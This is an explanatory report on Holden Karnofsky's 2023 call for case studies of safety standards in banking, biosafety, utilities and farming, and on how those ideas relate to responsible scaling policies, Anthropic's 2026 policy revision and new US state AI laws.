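# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 call for paid case studies of safety standards

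## What Karnofsky asked for and why

A standard is a published set of requirements that someone can check a company or product against. There are standards for how laboratories contain dangerous viruses and how much space farms give hens. Some are required by law, and others are voluntary. In an audit, someone other than the staff responsible checks whether a company meets the standard.

In a forum post on 26 May 2023, *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023), Holden Karnofsky offered to pay people to study how standards work in other industries, so that the people drafting standards for artificial intelligence (AI) could learn from them. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He was still Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, but he had been on leave since 8 March to work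 on AI risk directly. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI* (2023), he named safety standards as the first thing he would try. His reason was that AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within the decade, which he thought less likely than not but likely enough to worry him. Open Philanthropy paid for the studies on his recommendation.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, and thanks her in the post for help or suggestions. He has since joined Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile.

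Karnofsky wanted case studies of what he called social-welfare-based standards, which protect the public or animals. Fair Trade is one of his examples. Many other standards assure customers of quality or make products compatible with each other, and companies have an obvious profit motive to write those. He doubted that the profit motive would be enough to produce standards for preventing a global catastrophe.

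### The plan for AI

His plan begins with someone publishing a standard for AI companies. The author could be a government agency, an independent nonprofit or an industry association. A typical clause would tell a company to test its system for a particular dangerous ability, by a particular method, and to hold back release of any system that has the ability until certain safeguards are in place. (A lighter version would only make companies assess their risks and disclose them.)

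Everything after that depends on the standard being both protective and practical. It is protective if following it would significantly reduce important risks, and practical if a company could follow it without compromising its business more than that reduction clearly requires.

Karnofsky expected that if such a standard existed, some companies would announce that they would follow it, for several reasons. Managers might think the rules worth following and want everyone to know it. They might want good press or a better defence against lawsuits. Important employees, customers or investors might prefer that the company follow the standard. A company might also hope to get its competitors to follow it, because a risky release is harder to refuse when a rival will go ahead anyway. And a company that regards regulation as inevitable would benefit if legislators started from rules it can accept.

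Backing out after the announcement brings at least bad press. Drafters can then revise the standard as they learn, enforcement can become stricter, and the result can lay the groundwork for national and even international regulation.

Karnofsky expected three benefits from safety standards. Companies would have more to lose by releasing dangerous systems, so they would be less likely to do it. They would also feel less pressure to release a dangerous model before a competitor did. And they would have a business reason to do safety research, because a company that did it well could release powerful systems and still comply. He expanded on this last benefit that summer in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He compared AI companies with large drug companies, which have become very good at running trials and documenting safety because the US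 Food and Drug Administration requires it. He thought a good testing regime could push AI companies in the same direction.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked what would happen if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed up but Meta stayed out, since the least worried company would then pull ahead. Karnofsky agreed that this was a real risk. One remedy he suggested was an exemption allowing a company to release a dangerous system once it showed that someone else was about to. He also had some faith in peer pressure, because the last companies to hold out against farm animal welfare campaigns had come to look callous. He argued that even a scheme that collapsed after a few years would have changed what the leading companies worked on in the meantime. The exemption is a large concession because, as Wiblin objected, it allows the most reckless company to lead all the others. Legislation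 would close this gap, and Karnofsky hoped for it in the long term, but he was pessimistic about getting any soon.

In February, a reader named Ofer had raised a different worry in a comment on the announcement of Karnofsky's leave. Ofer warned that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so keep governments away, and that conflicts of interest could bias the people shaping it. Karnofsky replied that he would regularly disclose his own conflicts and might limit himself to advising without formal powers, but he did not address the point about self-regulation.

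### Why he wanted history

Past cases can provide evidence on whether voluntary rules lead to law or forestall it, which was one of several questions on which Karnofsky kept meeting disagreement. People also disagreed about who should write and revise AI standards, and how complex or expensive a standard could be before companies rejected it. They disagreed about whether outsiders should check a company's claim that its model lacks some dangerous ability, and who those outsiders could be. An auditor has to be independent of the company and still understand how it works inside, and these requirements are hard to meet together. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky described how serious this problem is in AI, where a model's abilities depend on how the tester prompts it and which tools it has, and the company usually knows far more about both than an outside auditor does.

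He had two further reasons for studying earlier standards. First, standards are hard to design from first principles because drafters don't know which problems they have overlooked, and another industry may have spent decades finding and solving those problems. Second, standards usually take a long time to form and spread, which would be too slow if transformative AI was close, so he wanted to "speedrun" the process. He conceded that no other industry is a perfect analogy for AI and that readers would have to judge what carries over.

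### His own study of farm animals

Before asking others for case studies, Karnofsky had done one small study himself, on farm animal welfare standards. It came out of a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals. Karnofsky said he had known very little about the subject beforehand.

Karnofsky learned that several standards compete. Some mostly codify what the industry already does, and nearly everyone adopts them. Others come from animal welfare nonprofits and are stricter, so fewer companies adopt them. The people who revise a standard probably try to keep participation about the same, so Karnofsky concluded that the first version could matter a great deal because it may set the level of ambition for years. A newcomer can still publish a rival standard later.

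The history of the certification schemes supports this only in part. Jones and Pawlinger (2017), in *Voluntary Standards and Their Impact on National Laws and International Initiatives*, compared two American schemes whose standards at launch copied those of Britain's RSPCA almost exactly. (Both wrote for the Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group with its own views on how strict standards should be.) The RSPCA then kept raising its requirements, while Certified Humane left its own roughly unchanged and American Humane lowered its own significantly, even allowing cages for laying hens. A first draft may have some influence, but who controls the revisions seems to matter at least as much.

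Bollard also stressed the role of activists, including protesters who take no part in writing standards. He believed their pressure had been important in a large wave of company commitments over the previous decade. The veal industry fits his account. After what Jones and Pawlinger describe as two decades of campaigning, two prominent American producers pledged in 2007 to stop using crates for calves within ten years. Their trade association then urged all its members to do the same.

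Another lesson was that a whistleblower or an undercover investigator may expose companies that sign up and then cheat, even without a formal audit, and that a false claim of compliance could amount to consumer fraud or securities fraud. For AI, this suggests that a public promise can bind a company somewhat before any inspector exists, but only if the promise is definite, because a vague one offers very little basis for a fraud claim. Jones and Pawlinger found many food companies making general statements instead. Kroger, the largest American grocery chain, encouraged its suppliers to stop confining pregnant pigs in crates but did not require them to, and published no figures on how many animals remained confined.

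Bollard advised holding "listening meetings" with companies and other affected parties before drafting gets far. Karnofsky passed this advice on to people working on AI standards.

### The cases he preferred, and the terms

Karnofsky pointed out one limit of farm welfare as a guide for AI standards. It is fairly easy to see whether a farm complies, while finding out what an AI system can really do may take a lot of knowledge and creativity. The International Organization for Standardization alone maintains almost 25,000 standards, so he told applicants which kinds he thought most useful.

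| What he looked for | An example from the post |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Biosafety standards for laboratories |
| Risks that are hard to assess | Financial regulation, such as the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers |
| Intense, even adversarial audits | SA8000, a labour standard that instructs auditors to interview dismissed workers away from the workplace |
| Graded conditions, with stronger safeguards for stronger signs of danger | The Large Financial Institution Rating System, for big American banks |
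| Failures as well as successes | Bond credit ratings, which missed risks and led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much of them |

Karnofsky especially wanted case studies of voluntary standards that had helped to shape later law. His post doesn't single out an example, but egg production provides one. In 2011, Oregon passed a law requiring anyone selling eggs in the state to meet, by 2026, standards equivalent to American Humane's certification for "enriched colony" cages, which are larger and better equipped than conventional ones. Washington State put the same cage standards into law that year. Both are cases of private certification shaping legislation, as Jones and Pawlinger say, but American Humane was the certifier that had lowered its standards, so its compromise on cages became law too. In other cases the law came first. Arizona and Florida banned crates for pregnant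 pigs before Smithfield, the largest American pork producer, promised in 2007 to phase them out.

Karnofsky offered to fund up to 50 hours of work per study, negotiable in special circumstances, at no less than $75 an hour. A 50-hour study would pay at least $3,750. Applicants did not need to be experts in the subject, but they had to be able to find out how a standard worked and answer his list of questions. He wanted the results to be public. When a commenter asked about confidential studies, he said he might consider them, but the bar for funding would be higher.

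Fifty hours is a little more than a working week, enough to learn how one standard works and talk to a few people who know it. It is probably too little to establish whether the standard prevented any harm, which Karnofsky also asked authors to address. The money went to many short studies rather than a few long ones, and the call eventually produced several dozen, as he reported in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024).

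### Can anyone verify that an AI system is safe?

The main objection in the comments came from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who questioned whether such lessons would carry over to AI. In some fields, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as safe, and people can write that agreement into a standard. The reader argued that AI has no such agreement, since nobody has a dependable way to check the safety of a very powerful system and experts disagree even about what kind of evidence would be enough. The reader supported the project but wanted studies of fields where the people setting standards had been just as confused and, lacking a checklist, had asked companies to provide evidence of safety.

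Koen Holtman, who sat on JTC21, the European committee writing technical standards to support the European Union's AI Act, replied while the Act was not yet law. He thought the difficulty was smaller than it looked, because a committee can always decline to agree. If its experts cannot settle on an evidence-based method for showing that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will give that type of system no way to comply. Where the law demands compliance, the system then stays off the market. Holtman added that the Act would offer companies some other legal routes, but that all of them would involve expert scrutiny. He also thought wildly unpredictable systems were the easiest cases for a committee, and granted that deciding when something is safe enough to sell is complicated in all but the most trivial fields.

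Holtman's answer works for the last stage of Karnofsky's plan, when the law enforces the standard. It is much weaker for the early stages, when the standard is voluntary and a company that finds no way to comply can decline to adopt it. A standard that excludes a company's main product would also be unlikely to meet Karnofsky's own test of practicality. Holtman's fallback also depends on experts withholding approval when the evidence is poor. The opposite happened with credit ratings, when institutions came to rely on an inadequate measure of risk.

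By the time his interview with Wiblin and Harris was published on 31 July 2023, Karnofsky had moved closer to the objector's view. He had found tests for dangerous abilities very hard to design, and he no longer thought the field was ready for a standard that prescribes exact practices, as farm welfare standards do. He thought it might be necessary to start by asking each company to set out which tests it runs, when it runs them, and how it would know that a model had become too dangerous to scale up further. His May post uses only the term "AI safety standards". The term "responsible scaling policy", which means an AI company's published policy tying its models' capabilities to the safeguards they need, became public later in 2023.

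## What the studies found

In June 2024, a little over a year after the call, Karnofsky published a spreadsheet linking to 40 studies. His project had paid for most of them. Some authors had worked unpaid, and others had adapted or sent in work they had done for another purpose. He had hoped to read all the studies and write up his reflections, but he released the links without doing so, so the list has no overall findings.

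| Field | Studies | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemistry | 8 | Drug development, laboratory biosafety, chemical plant security |
| Nuclear | 6 | American reactor regulation, international safeguards, liability for accidents |
| Finance | 5 | Bank capital rules, stress tests, card payment security |
| Aviation | 4 | The US Federal Aviation Administration, airline safety audits |
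| Cybersecurity | 2 | An American government framework, international information security standards |
| Environment | 2 | Forest certification, the EU's environmental audit scheme |
| Other | 13 | Car crash tests, Fair Trade, doping in boxing, precautions against moon life during Apollo 11 |

The list has little on cybersecurity, even counting the study of card payment security. A few entries are not really about standards, such as one on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example of international collaboration. The list includes only studies that Karnofsky had permission to share, and it lacks at least one public study written in response to his call, a detailed account of wildfires and California's electricity companies.

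### Banks

Banking has one of the most widely adopted standards. In 1974 a German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, collapsed after bad bets on the dollar, and American banks that had sold it Deutschmarks never received their dollars. Central bankers from the G10, a group of leading industrial countries, responded by forming the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee's members agree on standards, known as the Basel Accords, and each country then writes them into its own law and enforces them.

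One study on the list traces the history of the Basel accords through background research and interviews. The Basel Committee began with general principles for bank supervisors. Its first standard for bank capital, Basel I, came in 1988, 14 years after the collapse of Herstatt Bank. It required banks to hold more capital (the money that absorbs losses) against riskier assets. The motive was partly commercial, as American officials feared that Japanese banks would stay more profitable under laxer rules. Basel II extended the accords to more kinds of risk in 2004, and Basel III followed in 2010, after the financial crisis. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the accords to some degree, although the committee's members come from only 28.

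The study's author credited this reach mainly to consensus, which the committee builds by consulting governments, banks and the public for years before it publishes anything. It also helped that the G10 countries held most of the world's banking capital, and that everyone knew what a banking crisis looked like and wanted to avoid one. The author saw no such agreement about AI and was not keen on attempting a Basel-style international standard soon. The author still thought voluntary standards were worth having early, because they would establish the people and institutions that later standards need.

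However, wide adoption is weak evidence that a standard protects against risk. The author acknowledges that Basel I was too simple to control financial risk well, and the 2008 crisis came while countries were still implementing Basel II.

After that crisis, central banks began stress testing the banks they supervise. The regulator models what would happen to a bank's balance sheet in an imagined slump, such as one with 10% unemployment. An American bank that fails the test must submit a less risky plan for its capital, and the regulator can stop it from paying dividends. Citigroup failed the test in 2014 and lost 6% of its market value.

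The list's anonymous study of stress tests argues that secrecy was important to their success. The US Federal Reserve does not show banks its models, and central banks change the scenarios every year. An earlier American regulator had to tell the companies it tested, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, about any change to its model, and it left the model unchanged. Its worst scenario assumed that house prices would fall by 13%. They fell by 18%, and the two companies, which had passed easily, needed $191 billion in bailouts. The study concludes that AI companies should not know the details of safety tests in advance, because they would then build models to pass them.

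### Laboratories

The rules for combining DNA from different organisms are a rare case of safety rules that came before any disaster. Scientists could do this by the early 1970s, but nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In 1974 researchers agreed to pause these experiments. The following year scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming them gradually, with a review of the risks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories with NIH funding had to follow them, but they were voluntary for companies. When the research proved less risky than feared, the NIH gradually relaxed the rules, as the scientists who proposed them had intended.

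Rose Hadshar (2023), in *Overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, treats this as the main exception to a reactive pattern. She drew on published work and interviews with unnamed experts. American rules on dangerous pathogens date from 1996, after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and after a white supremacist obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress tightened them after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The SARS outbreak was an important reason for China's rules. Hadshar could not trace any particular biosafety standard to a laboratory accident, but accidents had harmed workers and released pathogens before the standards existed.

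The American rules now operate through the Federal Select Agent Program. For *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) reviewed the literature on the program and interviewed three former officials who had worked with it as inspectors. A laboratory must register before it can possess a listed pathogen, so the rules apply during research, well before there is a product to sell. They saw this as a good precedent for licensing the development of high-risk AI systems. They also found a serious gap, because the list covers pathogens already known to be dangerous, while the worst outbreak could come from an engineered one. Reformers have proposed assessing risks case by case, but the government has not adopted the idea, for unclear reasons.

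Canada has gone further. Hadshar's second study, *A case study of regulation done well*, describes a 2009 law, fully in force since 2015, that requires a licence for work with listed pathogens and toxins. A researcher who wants to use an organism that isn't in the government's database must first submit a risk assessment. The approximately 1,000 licensed organisations must report accidents, and the regulator does not punish them for doing so.

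Jeffrey Heninger studied institutional review boards, the committees that approve medical research on people. According to a summary by his research group, AI Impacts (2023), the boards arose after unethical experiments became public. Control of the research is both public and private, because the American government requires each institution to regulate its own research under federal rules instead of regulating it directly. The ethical principles behind those rules have spread around the world with little effort from the American government.

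### California's power lines

Three private utilities supply electricity to most of California, and their equipment can start catastrophic fires in dry weather. Coby Joseph (2023), in *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires*, traced how the state came to regulate this danger. Joseph drew on press reports, state documents, a book and interviews with four people, including a former deputy director of the state's wildfire safety office. He estimated that after the danger was clear and rising, it took five to ten years, or longer, for rules to have a real effect on all three companies.

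An early warning came in 2007, when equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. At state hearings the next year, activists proposed that utilities report every fire they caused and map the most dangerous areas. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the state's three big utilities, and Southern California Edison resisted. The reporting rule came in 2014 and the maps in 2018. In 2012 the state's utility regulator required fire prevention plans from San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison but let PG&E judge whether it needed one, and PG&E decided it did not. For a decade the regulator had no wildfire prevention specialist on its staff.

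In 2017 PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California. Legislators then made safety plans compulsory, but before the requirement took effect, an old PG&E line started the Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

The way the utilities make money explains much of the neglect. Regulators decide in advance how much a utility may charge customers for maintenance, and the company keeps whatever it doesn't spend, but it earns a fixed profit on new equipment. PG&E has since favoured burying its lines, although Southern California Edison found that covering lines with insulation provided four times as much safety per dollar.

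Under the new system each utility writes its own plan and the state approves it. Karnofsky came to favour a similar approach for AI in July 2023, when he suggested that each company could start by setting out its own tests. In 2020 the state approved all three utilities' plans despite finding "serious deficiencies" in each. Officials argued that a rejected company would have no plan to enforce, and that they could demand improvements every year. The people Joseph interviewed thought the risk had fallen considerably, though Joseph cautions that working with the regulator may have biased them. Enforcement has been slow. The state did not publish its finding that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its 2020 plan until February 2023.

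A utility whose plan passes can receive a safety certificate, which gives it better access to a state fund for fire victims. The state had never refused one when Joseph was writing, and a refusal would damage the company's finances and could raise electricity prices. Joseph feared that AI regulators could face the same problem if governments and businesses came to depend on particular systems. The case provides little evidence about another of Karnofsky's worries, that a cautious company will lose ground to a reckless one, because the utilities are monopolies.

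### Do voluntary rules lead to law or prevent it?

Supporters and critics of the NIH guidelines widely believed that the guidelines had prevented further regulation. One of Asilomar's organisers told Hadshar that the recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the issue away from the public and Congress. The reader who warned Karnofsky about self-regulation designed to keep governments away therefore had a precedent. But it is a poor guide to AI because the research turned out to be fairly safe, so nobody found out how well the guidelines would have held up against a serious danger, or what Congress would have done without them.

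Banks developed stress tests in the early 1990s, Basel II incorporated them, and after 2008 central banks built compulsory tests on the same techniques. The anonymous author thought this private practice made its way into law because using an existing practice saves policymakers work. The author also thought it highly plausible that AI companies' own practices would enter law in the same way.

Bad practice can become law in the same way. This happened with credit ratings, one of Karnofsky's examples, which failed before the 2008 crisis. In 1975, American rules began restricting some investors to securities that approved agencies had rated investment grade. The banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies helped design some of the products they rated.

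Something similar to the stress tests happened in California. Power lines there have devices that automatically restore power after a fault, and two of the utilities had long disabled theirs during the fire season. PG&E had not, and its devices may have contributed to a fatal fire in 2017. Legislation on the devices followed.

In California, as with the stress tests, companies had developed a practice voluntarily, but only a disaster made it compulsory for everyone. No disaster followed the NIH guidelines, which may explain better than their design why they remained guidelines. Canada fits neither pattern, because the government seems to have initiated its law, and Hadshar knew of no influence from earlier voluntary standards.

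### Do standards come before disasters?

Apart from the rules on recombinant DNA, most of the standards described here came after something had gone wrong. The two banking studies disagree about how far this applies to the Basel Accords. According to the Basel study, earlier market failures were pivotal, with Herstatt's collapse leading to the Basel Committee and the 2008 crisis leading to Basel III. In the stress test study, the accords count as partial evidence that rules can come without a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with that history.

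A disaster does not guarantee a quick response either. The Federal Reserve ran its first system-wide stress tests in 2009, within about a year of the worst of the financial crisis, because it already had the powers and the staff. California's regulator lacked the will and expertise to overcome the companies' opposition, and it needed new legislation after fires that killed dozens of people. The fires of 2007 and 2015 both killed people but changed little, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a moderate AI accident would produce good rules.

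The cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often safety rules come before a disaster. Disasters are easy to find in the historical record, but a standard that prevented one may go unnoticed. The list includes two more studies of precautions against hypothetical dangers, one on Apollo 11 and one on planetary protection, which aims to stop spacecraft from carrying life between worlds.

### What makes companies comply?

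Paul Berg, one of Asilomar's organisers, believed that companies followed the NIH guidelines more strictly than almost any academic laboratory, although only recipients of NIH funding were obliged to. Companies had more money for secure buildings, and he thought their neighbours would have picketed and closed them if they had been caught ignoring the rules. This is Berg's recollection decades later, and Hadshar cites no compliance figures to support it.

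The evidence from California is better. A utility there must compensate people for fires its equipment starts, even if it was not at fault. PG&E faced up to $30 billion in claims when it filed for bankruptcy in 2019, while the criminal court fined it $3.5 million for the Camp Fire. Joseph's interviewees thought this liability had influenced utilities much more than penalties had. Routine audits had even less influence, because as of November 2021 the utility regulator had never fined a company for violations found in one.

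But San Diego's utility and PG&E behaved very differently under the same liability rule. The San Diego company improved its fire prevention after residents sued it over the 2007 fire, and it supported regulation more than the other utilities did, while PG&E kept cutting maintenance. Liability seems to work best on a company that already believes the disaster can happen to it, which is a serious weakness when the first disaster could be enormous.

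Canada relies much more on goodwill. Its regulator gives laboratories time to correct problems, and in recent years laboratories have dealt with at least 98% of these on schedule. A Canadian official who had previously worked in tobacco regulation told Hadshar that people who work with pathogens want to be safe, while the tobacco industry had cared less about public health. The official also expected commercial motives to be stronger in AI than in biology. If so, Canada's methods may not work well for AI companies.

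### Did the standards reduce harm?

Karnofsky had asked for this too, and the evidence here is the weakest. By 2016 the American pathogen programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10 of the roughly 300 organisations then registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya took this as a sign that the programme was preventing risky behaviour. Canada had revoked no licences, and Hadshar took that as a sign of very high compliance. Either reading may be right, but the number of revocations is a poor measure of safety if some revocations and none can both count as success.

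Banking has a similar problem. Share prices moved unusually when regulators announced stress test results, so investors probably learned something new from them. It is much harder to establish whether the tests prevent crises, because crises are rare.

One expert told Hadshar that much of biosafety was "flying ~blind" for lack of data on outcomes, such as the number of incidents per year of laboratory work. The expert wanted better reporting before more rules. Canada now collects incident reports, and the number of exposures to pathogens has stayed roughly constant while the number of licences has grown. This is encouraging, but no comparable figures exist from before Canada's biosafety law.

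## What can be traced of their use in AI policy

There seems to be no public record of any AI policy that drew on the studies. Karnofsky called them "informative and helpful" when he released the list in June 2024, so he had evidently read some of them, but he does not appear to have since published the reflections he had planned to write. The studies may still have influenced people privately, because Karnofsky mostly promoted his ideas about AI standards in private discussions until late 2024. The only lesson he mentioned passing on, the advice about listening meetings, came from his own farm animal study, which he did before he asked anyone else for one.

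### From the call to if-then commitments

Karnofsky's later work is the best place to look for the studies' influence, because he commissioned them and then helped design the kind of policy that leading AI companies adopted. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, about four months after the call. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind by the middle of 2024.

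That left little time for the studies to shape the first policies. The basic idea of holding back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready was already in the call, before the studies were written.

Karnofsky explained this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. An if-then commitment names a "tripwire" capability and the safeguards that must be in place for any model that has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the model. His main example was a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that encode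 what the model has learned.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought formal industry standards and outside audits might start to get more emphasis in one to two years, and that regulators might be able to turn tested commitments into law in as little as two years.

In this paper and its notes, Karnofsky doesn't cite the case studies. He thanks people at METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Open Philanthropy and the three companies. In a sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), he proposes six tripwires and credits conversations with company teams, the American and British safety institutes, and subject experts.

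Some AI policy work draws on ideas from other fields. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. In the sequel, Karnofsky took an idea for testing models from the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The public list includes studies on both biosafety and nuclear subjects, but these ideas may not have come from them. Karnofsky had already named biosafety standards in the call itself, and none of the six nuclear studies is about the Livermore experiment.

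### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and he joined full-time in January 2025. The next month he started pushing for a fundamental revision. Anthropic released the revised policy, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and Karnofsky published his own reasons for the change the same day.

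Karnofsky says responsible scaling policies had three goals from the start. They were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of their own published standards would be embarrassing. They were also meant to try out practices that regulation could later require, and to build agreement about how dangerous AI systems were becoming. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's original description of the policies allowed a company to continue if competitors were building comparably dangerous models, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

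Many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause. That was a reasonable reading, because the first version committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic developed classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without something very like the policy. He is much less sure that the protection was worth the effort. He says the policy also led to more work on preventing the theft of model weights, but employees disagreed about whether they were supposed to be able to stop a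 sophisticated insider, and he worries that routine security work suffered.

The next level of safeguards was a bigger problem because it seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could well reach the capabilities that called for these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of these safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

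Karnofsky thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably achieve little, because some competitors would see it as an opportunity and the company could not prove that its models were dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that a company pausing in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

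The old policy also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the next threshold, because declaring that one had would have obliged the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. California's wildfire officials, whom he doesn't mention, also had a strong reason not to fail a company when they approved the utilities' deficient safety plans.

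### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations. The plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and on which it will grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems, probably with a lot of automation, that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program do. Karnofsky expects realistic goals to motivate people better than unattainable ones.

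Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The reports include models that Anthropic uses only internally. In some circumstances, but only at a very high level of capability, outside experts must review a report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models had not reached that level in February 2026, although the company was already running pilots.

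One question in the call was who could check an AI company's claims, and Karnofsky's reasons for setting the requirement so late bear on it. He worries that an unreasonable reviewer could do great damage, because the company could not easily argue about confidential details in public. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

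Karnofsky draws these points from Anthropic's situation and never mentions the case studies in his explanation of version 3.0. The closest he comes is saying that if governments suddenly became willing to act, he would recommend an "FDA-inspired regime" in which developers have to make the case that their systems are low-risk. The public list includes a study of drug regulation, but he had already compared AI companies with drug companies in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, two months after the call.

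### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He gave the company credit for admitting the change before it had to, and he did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would. His complaint was that other companies and governments now have less reason to trust the next commitment or to make sacrifices of their own.

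Mowshowitz's evidence includes a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thought the old policy was obviously unworkable, so he agreed with dropping it but wanted Anthropic held to account for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz also points to a change in the exceptions. The previous version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. He reads version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic is now willing to pass such a threshold first.

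Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. He rejects the idea that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself, and wants people to ask whether the new policy is better. When a reader said that people had made career decisions because of the promise, he replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He added that in his own writing he had always placed his hopes in regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses.

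His published work mostly supports him on that last point. In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky wrote that companies would delay their models "if needed", but he also suggested escape clauses and warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. Habryka says that Karnofsky, unlike other people at Anthropic, never described the policy to him as a firm promise. This defends Karnofsky much better than it defends the company, which, as Mowshowitz argues, benefited from the stronger impression its employees gave. Karnofsky is also not a neutral judge of Anthropic, since he disclosed in the Carnegie paper that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

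### How the call's hopes turned out

Karnofsky doesn't discuss the call when he explains version 3.0, but in 2023 he had concluded from farm animal standards that a first version could set the level of ambition for years. By 2026 he was frustrated that people treated what he had always considered a "v1" as a "sacred cow", and he said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected revisions to be so hard.

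Karnofsky's own case study had given him some warning of the resistance, although at Anthropic it came from people who saw any weakening as a breach of faith, not from a wish to keep companies taking part. Anthropic had to follow the policy but also controlled its revisions, and it eventually withdrew the requirements in the first version that it thought it could not meet alone. American Humane had also been free to lower its own farm standards.

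Karnofsky's call expressed the hope that standards would ease competitive pressure. Other companies did publish similar policies, as he had hoped, but he no longer believes that any frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) will slow down significantly because of such a policy.

His hope that voluntary rules would shape law has come closer to being fulfilled. Three American states have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

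| Law | Status in December 2026 | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of safety incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

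Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform the California and New York laws. A company might be expected to say this, but Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for it, in an essay that accuses the company of breaking its word.

Karnofsky is less satisfied, and wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. One reader objected that under the European Union's code of practice, companies are to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and that the California and New York laws require companies to follow their own frameworks. These are real obligations, but they leave much to the company's judgment, and a company that weakens its framework also weakens what the law requires of it. Illinois has since gone further on one of the call's questions, whether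 outsiders should check a company's claims. Karnofsky had thought it might be possible by about now to write particular if-then commitments into law, but none of the three states has done so.

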